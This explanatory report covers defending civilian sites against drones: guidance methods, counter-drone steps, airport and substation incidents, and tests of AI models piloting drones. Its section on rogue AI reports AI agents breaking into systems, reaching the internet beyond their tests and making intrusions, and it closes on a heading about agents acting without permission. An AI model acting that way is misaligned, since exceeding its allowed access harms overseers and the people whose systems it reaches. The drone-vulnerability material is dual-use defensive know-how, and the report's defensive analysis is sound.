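# Protecting civilian infrastructure from drone attacks, including attacks directed by an AI system

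## Drones, counter-drone systems and what an AI-directed attack would be

A drone is an aircraft with no person on board. Laws and manuals usually use the term unmanned aircraft system (UAS), because the aircraft is only one part of the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes a US military definition that includes the equipment, network and personnel that control the aircraft. A counter-drone system, or C-UAS, is equipment that detects, tracks, identifies or stops drones. Armies have the most experience with them, but airports, power companies, stadium operators and police forces now want them too, because a cheap drone can carry a camera, contraband or an explosive over a fence that keeps out people and vehicles.

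Protecting civilian sites from drones differs from military defense in more than scale. Most drones that come near a power plant or a stadium are harmless, and the law restricts who may jam or shoot down the rest.

### The drones that matter

Most drones seen at civilian sites are small multirotors, which are battery-powered, have four or more propellers and can hover. A camera model such as the DJI Mavic 3 weighs about a kilogram, reaches roughly 70 km/h and can fly for half an hour or a little longer. Its pilot is usually within a few kilometres, and it can carry little besides its camera. Multirotors for farming and delivery can lift tens of kilograms, but over shorter distances.

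Racing-type drones are multirotors too, but faster and more agile. They are also called first-person-view (FPV) drones because their pilots steer by live video from a camera in the nose, often through goggles. Both armies in Ukraine use them as weapons. They can fly at well over 100 km/h and typically carry a kilogram or two, and battery life limits most of them to about 20 km from the launch point. These figures are rough because builders assemble the drones from parts and trade speed against payload and range.

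Long-range one-way attack drones are small pilotless aeroplanes that carry a warhead into the target. The best-documented is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, gives it a mass of 200 kg, a wingspan of 2.5 to 3 m, a speed of about 180 km/h, a payload of 20 to 50 kg and a cost of $20,000 to $50,000. Estimates of its range run from 1,000 to 2,500 km. Ukrainian military intelligence lists a flight time of 10 to 12 hours in War & Sanctions' *GERAN-2 (Shahed-136)* (2025), which is consistent with the higher estimates, since ten hours at 180 km/h comes to 1,800 km. For newer versions, *Russian Geran Shahed Drones* gives a speed of around 300 km/h for a jet-powered model, and a warhead of up to 90 kg if the drone carries less fuel.

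"Small" has different meanings in US law and US military counter-drone policy. In law, a small unmanned aircraft weighs less than 55 pounds (25 kg), which covers camera drones and racing-type drones. The military policy uses the word for anything up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), according to the Congressional Research Service. A system sold against "small" drones may therefore be meant for a quadcopter, or for a Shahed that weighs two hundred times as much.

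### Guidance and the signals it gives off

A defender's options against a drone depend at least as much on how it navigates as on its size, because the guidance method determines which signals the drone emits and which it needs.

| Guidance method | Radio the drone must send | Radio a pilot must send | What the flight depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live radio link | Video and position reports | Commands | An unbroken link |
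| Satellite-navigation waypoints | None | None | Satellite signals, sometimes with inertial sensors as backup |
| Fibre-optic cable | None | None | An intact cable |
| Onboard vision | None | None | A usable camera view and software that can interpret it |

Drones are ordinarily controlled over a live radio link. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a constant exchange between aircraft and ground station, often with a video relay that lets the pilot fly beyond line of sight. Because both ends transmit, a radio sensor can find the drone, the pilot or both. The simplest response is to find the pilot and ask them to land, which is how state and local first responders most often deal with a drone, according to *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a webinar by a laboratory of the US Department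 of Homeland Security. Jamming disrupts the same link by drowning it in radio noise.

A drone on waypoints follows a list of coordinates loaded before take-off. It works out its position from satellite signals, which it can receive without transmitting anything. The Shahed-136 flies this way; the OSMP, an online catalogue of munitions, calls it a "pseudo-missile" that heads for preset coordinates, using inertial navigation (dead reckoning from the drone's own motion sensors) alongside the satellite receiver. There is no nearby pilot for the police to find and no control link to jam. The satellite signal is still a weak point, because civilian drones use unencrypted GPS, and Shrestha and colleagues explain that a slightly stronger false signal can displace the true one. Many consumer drones also send data to their owners while flying a preset route, so the "none" in the table means only that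 a drone can fly without transmitting.

A fibre-optic drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries commands and video as light, so the pilot has a full live picture and neither end emits radio signals that a sensor could detect or a jammer could disrupt. The cable's length limits the drone's range, commonly to 10 to 20 km, and the spool's weight reduces the payload it can carry. Unlike the two silent methods, this one still relies on a human to fly the drone.

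With onboard vision, a drone's computer steers by comparing camera images with a stored map or with types of object it was trained to recognize. Some drones use vision only in the last seconds of flight, after a pilot has marked the target, while others use it for much more of the flight. A drone is autonomous if it completes its flight using onboard navigation, with no live link to a pilot, whether it navigates by waypoints, vision or both.

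DHS calls a drone "dark" if it flies autonomously or uses a radio protocol that the sensor does not recognise. The US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* lists radar, radio, imagery and acoustic sensors, and only the radio sensor needs the drone to transmit. The other three can still detect a dark drone from its radar reflection, its image or its noise, though each of these signals is harder to work with than a clear radio transmission.

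### Remote ID

Lawful drones in the United States also broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that works much like a number plate and is not used for steering. It can be sent over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, for example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires it of any drone that is registered or must be registered, according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*. This covers every drone flown under Part 107, the rule for commercial flying, and recreational drones above 0.55 pounds (250 g), according to an FAA notice.

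A drone with built-in equipment broadcasts its serial number, location, altitude, velocity, emergency status, a timestamp and the position of the control station from take-off to shutdown. Owners of older drones can attach a module, which, according to the FAA's list of data fields, broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's position and omits the emergency status. People nearby can receive the broadcast, but it carries no name or address, and only the FAA and law enforcement can match it to a registration.

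Someone planning an attack has no reason to comply with Remote ID rules. A missing signal is also weak evidence of a threat, since the FAA lets pilots fly without Remote ID in designated areas and grants exemptions for research and some light shows. The US infrastructure-security agency, CISA, suggests that site owners consider installing Remote ID receivers. In practice, these help guards rule out harmless drones, such as those flown by wedding photographers or roof inspectors, so they have fewer unknown drones to worry about.

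### The chain every defence follows

Defending against drones requires six steps, in this order: detect, track, identify, decide, stop and recover. DHS teaches a shorter version that ends with "mitigate", the term in US law for disrupting, seizing, disabling or destroying a drone. At a civilian site, deciding and recovering should each be a separate step.

Detection means that a sensor reports a drone, or something that might be one. DHS warns that some systems, depending on their settings, report any object in view, including birds and airliners. Tracking joins reports over time into a path. Identification can be as broad as the manufacturer or radio protocol, or as specific as the exact model or the address of the drone's modem. Detection, tracking and identification do not reveal the drone's purpose.

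Someone has to decide which drones might be threats. CISA's *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance* (2025) says that most drone activity near critical infrastructure is probably harmless and follows the rules, but that flight patterns and other indicators can show which flights need a closer look. This will get harder as traffic grows. In *Computing on the Fly*, the report of a US computing-research workshop, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) cite an FAA projection that the number of commercial drones will triple to 2.6 million by 2035, and they expect autonomous flight to replace much manual piloting. If these forecasts are right, the lack of a pilot's radio signal will become a weaker sign of hostile intent.

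Methods of stopping a drone range from jamming to nets and projectiles. Recovery begins when the drone is on the ground, where it may be carrying a dangerous load and will hold evidence. CISA has published separate advice on handling downed drones. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Three Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Security Guidance Products*, water utilities regularly report finding drones on their property.

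The steps up to and including stopping the drone work in series, so the defence fails if any one of them fails. If each of the first five steps succeeds nine times in ten, and failures are independent, the defence stops the drone only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real steps can be much less reliable. In one DHS test, a short-range radar located the drone at least once in 65% of flights but classified or identified it correctly in only 20 of 132 cases. Operators relying on that radar alone would often have known that something was in the air but not what it was. Combining several kinds of sensor partly solves this problem, which is why the DHS webinar recommends it.

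A defence can run out of time even when every device works. A drone at 180 km/h covers 5 km in 100 seconds, and the jet-powered version at 300 km/h takes one minute. Within that time the defender has to confirm the track, identify the drone, reach whoever holds the authority to act, and act. A site with excellent sensors can detect the drone but not stop it, unless the site has the legal power to jam or can quickly reach somebody who does.

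### Three meanings of an AI-directed attack

Strictly defined, an AI-directed attack is a physical attack in which an AI system, rather than people, does the planning, coordination or piloting. People also use the phrase more loosely for three situations that differ in who makes the decisions, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

In the mildest form of AI involvement, people carry out the attack and use AI tools to help, for instance to plan it or to write software. The people choose the target, obtain the drones and launch them. Police can investigate, deter and arrest them as they would any other attackers. Unless the tools take over the planning, coordination or piloting, this is an ordinary drone attack by better-equipped attackers.

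In the next type of attack, people launch an autonomous drone and set the attack's bounds, but software on the drone flies it and may pick the final target. This has very probably happened. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) relays New York Times reporting that the onboard system, not a human commander, made the final strike decision, and that the drone was heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall and exploded. *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (DroneXL, 2026) identifies the aircraft as a Molniya with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that students and hobbyists can buy.

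The case rests on wreckage and expert judgement, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a newsletter that also draws on the New York Times, reports that investigators found no antenna and no link to an operator. This is stronger evidence than an onboard computer, which a piloted drone can also carry. People had still sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software chose what to hit once it got there. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone with a similar limit, as it selected its target with the help of a map that a human had drawn.

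The remaining possibility is an attack that a rogue AI plans and runs. A rogue AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorise and resists correction. No person would have wanted the attack. The AI would have to obtain drones, or take control of someone else's, and decide to direct them at a target. As of late November 2026, no such attack is publicly known.

Loss of control over AI systems has already happened, with many examples in 2026. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models were mistakenly connected to the internet during tests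 and reached real systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell regards these events as serious and says in the same article that "so far they're occurring in cyberspace". Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* gives examples including intrusions into company networks and a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, but adds that attacks in which humans direct the agents are much more common.

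Two widely read stories about AI and drones concern hypothetical attacks. In 2023 a US Air Force official's account of a rogue drone that targeted humans spread widely online, but *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reported that it was a "thought experiment". The second story is about AI "worms", malicious programs that use an AI model to copy themselves from device to device. Anthropic researchers got small models to do this on household devices under simplified conditions. In Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones*, Giuseppe Serio of the security company Upstream calls a spread to drones and cars an increasingly realistic risk, but acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated such a worm in the real world. Because his company has a commercial interest in the subject, this acknowledgement deserves more weight than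 his warning.

The lack of a public case is decent evidence that no large attack by a rogue AI has taken place, because drone strikes leave debris and witnesses. It is weaker evidence against small or failed attempts. Wreckage can show how a drone steered, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but not who or what gave the order. A rogue AI could in principle use a simple drone that follows preset waypoints, and people can launch a highly autonomous one, so investigators would need records of the purchases, accounts and computers behind the flight to tell the two cases apart.

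## What drones have done at civilian sites

Outside war, drones have shut airports and been used in a few attempts at sabotage or murder. None of the best-known of these cases damaged a power plant or hurt a spectator. In wartime, drones have set fire to oil facilities and made a hole in the shelter over a nuclear reactor.

Anyone planning from these cases should first check whether a drone was there. Police can confirm one by recovering it, catching its pilot or obtaining a clear recording. Witness reports are weaker evidence, especially at night. In late 2024 thousands of people in the north-eastern United States reported mysterious drones, and investigators concluded that most of them had seen authorised drones or mistaken something else for a drone. But military officials confirmed some unauthorised drone flights over defence installations in the same weeks, so a wave of mostly mistaken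 reports can include real intrusions.

### Airport closures

Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, closed its only runway on the evening of 19 December 2018 after a security officer reported two drones near the perimeter. Several times the next day, managers prepared to reopen it, and each time somebody reported another drone. Flights stopped for 30 hours, according to the BBC's *Gatwick Airport drone attack*, and the closure disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers.

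Sussex Police received 129 reports of drone activity and judged 109 of them credible because they came from people such as pilots, airport staff and police officers. The activity occurred in 12 periods of 7 to 45 minutes, and witnesses described two drones flying at once in six of them. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reports that the police concluded from this that at least two drones had flown, and that whoever flew them knew the airport in detail. Detectives investigated and ruled out 96 people, and closed the case in September 2019 without finding a culprit. The investigation cost £790,000.

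There are good reasons to doubt the police conclusion. The police received no photograph or video of a drone, and nobody found wreckage. Days after the closure, a senior detective said there might never have been a drone. His chief constable insisted there had been, but conceded that some later sightings may have been of the police's own drone. The 109 credible reports are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because people at the airport were looking for drones after the first alarm, so the reports were not independent. Even careful witnesses, such as pilots and police officers, have trouble judging the size or range of a distant light in a dark sky. The Gatwick sightings are therefore unconfirmed, although the incident remains the standard example of a drone attack on an airport.

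A mistaken response can also harm people. The police arrested a nearby couple because they were drone enthusiasts, then released them without charge and later paid them £200,000.

Even if every report was accurate, the 12 bouts of flying lasted less than nine hours in total, while the airport was closed for 30. For most of that time it stayed shut because nobody could show that the sky was clear. The police say that hurriedly installed military and private equipment let the airport reopen, though it did not lead them to a drone or a pilot. Sensors can still be very useful to a site that has no power to stop a drone, if they let it resume work sooner.

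Reported drone sightings disrupted airports again in the autumn of 2025. Copenhagen airport closed for about four hours on the night of 22 September after reports of large drones, and Oslo suspended flights that night too. Munich stopped flights on two consecutive nights in early October, and Brussels closed for part of an evening in November. The airports reopened when the sightings stopped. As at Gatwick, nobody is known to have shot anything down or arrested a pilot who was responsible. Several European leaders suspected Russia, which denied involvement, but in the following weeks no authority publicly produced a drone or an operator from the Copenhagen or Munich closures. Reuters still called those two cases "suspected drone alerts" in a June 2026 report on the counter-drone industry.

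These alarms have led many sites to buy counter-drone equipment. Analysts told Reuters that the market is worth $3 billion to $7 billion and growing by around 20% a year. Avinor, which runs 43 Norwegian airports, has installed a detection system because civilian drones had caused delays. Greg Falco, a professor at Cornell University, said buyers were in "panic mode" and that he was seeing "so much snake oil". A site that buys equipment in the week after a scare at a nearby site is probably buying it for a threat that nobody has yet identified.

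### Attempted sabotage and plots

The first known attempt to attack the US power grid with a drone came in July 2020, when a drone crashed on a rooftop near a substation in Pennsylvania. CNN's *Drone at Pennsylvania electric substation was first to 'specifically target energy infrastructure'* (2021) describes a bulletin about the incident from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center. The agencies, which had reviewed drone incidents back to 2017, concluded that somebody had modified the drone for a single flight, probably to damage the electrical equipment. The drone did not damage the equipment or disrupt the power supply.

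According to The War Zone's *Likely Drone Attack On U.S. Power Grid Revealed In New Intelligence Report*, officials believed that the aircraft was a DJI Mavic 2, a small camera drone. Investigators had the drone, so its presence is certain, but the agencies wrote "likely" because they inferred its purpose from its modifications and where it came down. No published account suggests that a guard or a device intervened, so the attack most probably failed because of a drone fault or pilot error. The agencies still did not know who had flown the drone when they circulated their bulletin in October 2021, 15 months after the crash.

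In Nashville, the FBI knew about the would-be attacker months in advance. Skyler Philippi, a 24-year-old from Columbia, Tennessee, pleaded guilty in September 2025 to attempting to destroy an energy facility and attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a term that in US law includes ordinary bombs. The Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon* describes how the plot developed. In June 2024 he told an FBI informant that he wanted to commit a mass shooting. By July he was talking to another informant about substations. He studied earlier attacks on substations, decided that guns would not do enough damage, and settled on flying a single drone with explosives into one. In September he scouted the site and ordered explosives from undercover FBI employees.

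Agents arrested Philippi near the substation on 2 November 2024, with the drone switched on and the device beside it. According to the local newspaper Nashville Scene, he had built the drone himself and test-flown it near the town of Franklin, and the bombs the undercover team supplied were inert. The flight therefore could not have caused an explosion, and an official's statement that the attack could have cut power to thousands of homes describes what Philippi intended. He admitted his intent in court, but it is uncertain whether he could have obtained a working device without the FBI's help.

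The largest alleged plot targeted UFC Freedom 250, a mixed martial arts event that President Trump hosted at the White House on 14 June 2026. Prosecutors allege that a group planned to detonate small explosive drones over the north side of the arena, so that officials would evacuate and snipers could shoot at them in the fleeing crowd. According to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*, one defendant wrote that the group needed five teams of three, each with a drone operator, and members discussed pooling $1,300 for the drones and explosives. If the allegation is true, the plan depended more on how the organisers responded to the drones than on the drones hitting anyone. For event planners, this means that emptying a venue at the first sight of a drone can itself put people in danger.

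Reuters' *FBI says it thwarted plot to attack White House UFC event* (2026) reports that the case began when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect in Ohio called the local police because her son was buying weapons and talking to worrying people online. The FBI learned of the threat on 10 June, four days before the event, although the suspect told investigators that members of the group had been in contact since about March. After his arrest, others in the group allegedly continued planning without him. Agents made further arrests over the weekend of the event, which took place without incident. Prosecutors have charged eight men with conspiring to commit murder and to provide material support to terrorists, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026). NDTV's *Gonna Be A F\*\*\*ing Bloodbath* reports that all the defendants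 have pleaded not guilty.

AP's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026) found the court record unclear on how close the men were to acting. According to NDTV, FBI Director Kash Patel said that his agency had stopped drones armed with explosives, but the seizures the Justice Department describes consist of guns, ammunition and tactical gear, with no drones or explosives. One defendant allegedly wrote that he had one drone and was working on more, which is well short of what five teams would need. Vice President Vance argued that the plot must have had "serious funding", but the group's messages concern $1,300. The suspect from Ohio told officers that he had never met the others in person. For now, the case is decent evidence that a group of strangers will discuss a drone attack involving several teams, but it does little to show that such a group can carry one out.

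The same people allegedly discussed other targets. Federal affidavits mention power grids, and an FBI complaint described in CBS News' *California man indicted following probe into threats against White House UFC event* also lists AI data centres and satellite facilities in California. Operators of such sites have reason to follow plots against public events, since the attackers may not have settled on a target.

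### Strikes on civilian sites in wartime

On 14 February 2025 a single drone got through the defence and hit the New Safe Confinement at Chernobyl, the steel arch that covers the reactor destroyed in 1986. Ukraine said Russia had sent a long-range attack drone with an explosive warhead, and Russia denied it. The explosion tore a hole in the roof and started a fire in the insulation that smouldered for weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had staff at the site, reported no rise in radiation. It later found that the arch could no longer confine radioactive material as designed, although the load-bearing structure had survived.

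The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, brought drone attacks to some of the busiest commercial sites in the Middle East. Reuters lists drone strikes at Dubai airport and fires started by debris from intercepted drones at the Fujairah Oil Zone in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's cloud-computing division also reported drone damage to its data centres in the Gulf, which interrupted service for customers who had no part in the war.

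Fujairah is the most important case for choosing a defence. The defenders hit the drones there, but falling debris still set the oil terminal on fire. Such debris includes unburnt fuel and perhaps the warhead, and it would be worse if it fell on a stadium full of people.

### Which attackers to prepare for

Careless pilots are the most common intruders at a site. By 16 June 2026, less than a week into the football World Cup, the FBI's offices in Miami and Atlanta had seized 35 recreational drones near venues, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). In January 2015, the Secret Service locked down the White House in the middle of the night after an off-duty federal employee accidentally crashed a drone on the grounds.

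Lone attackers and small groups are much rarer, and the known cases probably make police detection look more reliable than it is. Philippi confided in informants, and the Ohio suspect worried his mother. Whoever flew the Pennsylvania drone apparently gave nobody a reason to call the police, and the first sign of that attack was the crashed drone on a roof. Investigators discover the plots that people talk about, so a site should not count on months of notice.

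A state can send more drones than any of these attackers, with heavier warheads and from much further away. The distance gives the defender time, because a Shahed-136 launched from 200 km away takes over an hour to arrive and national air defences may be tracking it. But a state can also launch small drones from close by, as Ukraine did against Russian air bases in June 2025, and the site may then have no warning.

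The table turns these cases into planning assumptions. With so few incidents, the numbers of drones are judgements and not measured frequencies.

| Attacker | Drones to plan for | Likely guidance | Warning to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless pilot | One at a time, but many in a day at a big event | Live radio link, often with Remote ID | None before take-off; the radio signal usually reveals drone and pilot |
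| Lone attacker | One | Live radio link, possibly preset waypoints | Months if the attacker confides in somebody, otherwise none |
| Organised group | Two to five, more if the group has money and skill | Live radio links, with one pilot for each drone | Days or weeks if a member or relative talks, otherwise none |
| State | One or a few in a covert flight; dozens to hundreds in war | Waypoints, fibre-optic cable or onboard vision, as well as radio | Minutes to hours for long-range drones; possibly none for drones launched nearby |

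Outside war, civilian sites have certainly faced careless pilots and at least two sabotage attempts, each using a single drone. Both attempts were against American substations, though the Pennsylvania pilot may have had help. The only evidence of organised groups targeting civilian sites is one alleged plot, in which no drone is known to have taken off. States are suspected of involvement in the European closures of 2025, but nobody has proved it.

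It therefore makes sense for most sites to prepare first for harmless drones and false alarms, which are common and can be expensive, and then for one to five small drones with human pilots. A power plant or airport in a country at risk of war must also consider long-range attack drones. It cannot expect to defeat a large salvo with its own equipment, so its money is better spent on links to the national air defence and on limiting the damage from drones that get through.

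## What an AI system could add to a drone attack

Most of the attackers described so far were constrained by human limits. A small group can fly only as many radio-controlled drones as it has pilots. One of the alleged UFC plotters thought the plot needed fifteen people, and the FBI stopped Philippi because he told others what he wanted to do. An AI system that did part of the work would ease some of these limits, whether it helped human attackers or pursued an attack of its own.

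An attacker has to choose a target, obtain aircraft and a payload, bring them within range, fly the aircraft, coordinate them if there are several, and adapt when something goes wrong. There is a good deal of public evidence on AI flying drones, less on AI coordinating them, and almost none on AI obtaining them or getting them to a launch point.

| Job | What AI systems had done by late 2026 | What people still did |
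|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Recognised types of object on camera and, in a few reported strikes, picked the point to hit | Decided what to attack, and where |
| Obtaining aircraft and payload | No publicly known case | Bought, assembled and armed the drones |
| Placing them within range | No publicly known case | Transported the drones and set them up for launch |
| Piloting | Flew slow test flights to a named object; steered weapons over the last few hundred metres | Flew most combat drones for most of the way |
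| Coordinating | Directed two real drones, and larger groups in simulation | Planned and timed every known large attack |
| Adapting | Revised orders during tests; carried on to a target after the radio link failed | Dealt with breakdowns, delays and suspicious bystanders |

"Choosing a target" can mean recognising an object or deciding what to attack. Fairly simple software can recognise a lorry in a camera image. Deciding to attack a particular airport requires a purpose, and in every known drone strike people supplied that purpose. A rogue AI would need a purpose of its own, but it would need little special skill to find a target, since the locations of airports and stadiums are public.

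### Tests of AI pilots

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can now take in camera images as well as text, and researchers have begun using them to fly drones. The most thorough test so far, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models a view from the drone's camera and an instruction such as "go to the white car". At each step the model chose to fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to reason or declare that it had arrived. Ordinary control software carried out the choice and kept the drone stable. A run succeeded if the model declared arrival while the target was in view and within 5 m in outdoor simulations or 1.5 m in real flights.

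Other groups have run narrower tests. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (Lim, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on finding and flying to objects in simulation. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one written instruction into a search by several simulated drones. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes tests in which language models commanded two real quadcopters, one after the other, inside a netted cage.

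| Test | Task | Setting | Runs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Find and reach an object | Simulation | Few | 40% |
| Park and colleagues | Reach a named object, still or moving | Simulation, one drone | 160 per model | 64% |
| Park and colleagues | The same | One real drone | 20 per model | 55% |
| Park and colleagues | Divide up a search and reach the right place | Simulation, four drones | 30 per model | 93% |
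| Park and colleagues | Read three signs, add the numbers and go to the matching place | Two real drones | 6 per model | 83% |
| *UAV-SwarmAgent* | Locate an incident | Simulation, several drones | 255 in total | 96% |
| The netted-cage test | Complete a commanded flight | Two real aircraft, flown separately | 27 in total | 25 of 27 |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the systems, because the tasks differ so much. The cage test had a speed limit of 2 m/s, a ceiling of 3 m, software that refused unsafe commands and a human pilot ready to take over. The paper describes the flights as demonstrations and does not treat 25 out of 27 as a success rate. Both failures were flights that the model called off.

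Slow decision-making is the clearest weakness. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model in the single-drone simulations, needed a median of 3.5 seconds for each decision. That was tolerable when the drone flew at no more than 1.2 m/s and the moving targets outdoors moved at 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace. A racing-type drone at 100 km/h travels almost 100 m in 3.5 seconds. In the real flights, where the video and command links added delay, the model reached stationary targets in nine of ten attempts and moving targets in none of ten.

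A much smaller model did better after Park and colleagues trained it on examples of drone control. It took 0.6 seconds per decision and reached moving targets in five of ten real attempts. Its overall lead over Gemini, 11 successes in 20 flights against 9, could easily be luck, but the gap on moving targets is less likely to be. The model's size matters more to defenders than its score, because a model that small could fit on a drone's own computer and need no link to a data centre. However, Park and colleagues measured its speed on a data-centre chip, so it could be slower on a drone.

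Results in the coordination tests depended on how the models divided the work. When one model flew four simulated drones directly, the leading commercial models took about seven seconds for each round of decisions, and Gemini succeeded in half its runs. When Gemini only gave written orders and a separate model flew each drone, it succeeded in 28 of 30 runs. A run counted as a success if any one drone reached the goal, so the four drones did not necessarily arrive together in those 28 runs. The real flights used only two drones because more than two interfered with one another's Wi-Fi.

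It is unclear how far such results would carry over to large fleets. Butler and colleagues warn that coordination software that works in simulation may oscillate or deadlock with real vehicles, and they propose a first demonstration with 1,000 drones by 2028. They are writing about civil fleets, which must not hurt anyone, whereas an attacker could accept collisions and losses. Drones that all fly to preset coordinates hardly need coordination, as Russia's mass launches of Shahed-type drones show. AI coordination would therefore add most where the target moves or the plan has to change in flight.

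These tests weaken the assumption that a small group attacking a site would need a pilot for each drone. One person could now plausibly supervise several drones flying slowly to a stationary target. However, no one tried to stop the drones in these tests, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack against a defended site.

### Autonomy on the battlefield

Armies in Ukraine have gone further than the laboratories, with much simpler software. They usually use terminal guidance, in which onboard vision takes over from the pilot for the final approach, when frontline jamming often cuts the radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one Ukrainian model that takes over for the last 500 m, or 18 seconds of flight at 100 km/h, and reports that dozens of military units use it.

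AI guidance was still rare in 2024. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine contracted for that year, only 10,000 definitely used it, according to Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS (Breaking Defense, 2025). Trench Art, which covers the war, reports that the technology spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, describes models with a range of 30 to 200 km that home in on their targets semi-autonomously, and reports that analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by drones of this range class in May 2026. Nobody has published a reliable total, but AI-guided drones are probably still a small share of the millions that both sides have used.

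Terminal guidance seems to work very well. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a CSIS estimate that it raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. The estimate comes from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and it applies to a battlefield full of jammers. At a site with no jamming, a skilled pilot would hit more than 10–20% of the time without AI, so the gain from terminal guidance would be smaller.

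Evidence is weaker for drones that carry out an entire attack without human control. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and finds that human oversight remains critical in decisions to strike. The best evidence of greater autonomy comes from the wreckage of Russian V2U drones. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that Ukrainian analysts recovered V2Us with an onboard AI computer, and that versions from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them. It is less certain how they chose their targets, since a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no radio either. The case for autonomy in the Zaporizhzhia strike rests on similar evidence.

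Other claims rest mostly on the word of officials or sellers. A former Ukrainian defence minister said that a drone had selected targets in Crimea without communication from a pilot, and that it was not yet in mass production. Ukraine reportedly also used autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but McAuliffe notes reports that they had been programmed in advance, which casts doubt on whether they chose targets themselves. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported test in which a machine made the final decision to kill, but treats the report as unverified. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the 500-metre system, told NPR that a large technological lead "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but no public evidence supports a figure that large for drones.

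Keeping a human operator is partly a choice. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert argues that operators will still be needed in the medium term, because a drone flying 200 km on its own could make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians. Terrorists or a rogue AI might not care about harming civilians, but they would still want to avoid errors, since a drone that attacks the wrong target has failed.

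### How much work a large attack took

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from lorries parked a few miles away. Ukraine claims to have hit 41 aircraft. Two US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even by the US estimate, this was the most damaging close-range drone attack on record. Journalists and the SBU have since described how it came about.

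Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb took 18 months to plan. *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence*, from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), describes a front company inside Russia with rented offices and warehouses, five trucks and hired drivers. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, retelling a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that a married couple living in Russia ran this network after the SBU vetted them with polygraph tests. They assembled 150 drones and recruited drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The remote pilots trained for months, and President Zelenskyy said that each drone had its own pilot.

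People were also the main source of problems. Espreso's *Ukraine's Spider's Web operation nearly derailed by drunk drivers, last-minute discovery* (2025) reports that the SBU had planned to strike on 9 May but postponed because some drivers were drunk after the spring holidays. One driver discovered the drones and telephoned his employer, who convinced him with a story about monitoring wildlife. Another died when his load caught fire. Janes' *Activity analysis* reports that the strike on one of the five target bases failed because munitions exploded on the way.

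AI probably played a small part at most in Operation Spider's Web. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, it probably helped to stabilise and aim the drones, but there is no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. With perfect AI pilots, the SBU could have done without months of pilot training and perhaps a hundred pilots. It would still have needed the couple, the warehouse, the trucks, the drivers and most of the 18 months.

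The operation is a poor guide to how long smaller attacks take to prepare. The SBU had to move more than a hundred armed drones through a hostile country, in one case to a base over 4,000 km from Ukraine. Whoever flew the Pennsylvania drone needed one camera drone and a nearby launch site. Preparation time rises steeply with the number of drones, the distance and the secrecy involved, and it can be very short for a single drone launched by someone who lives near the target.

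### AI agents that acted without permission

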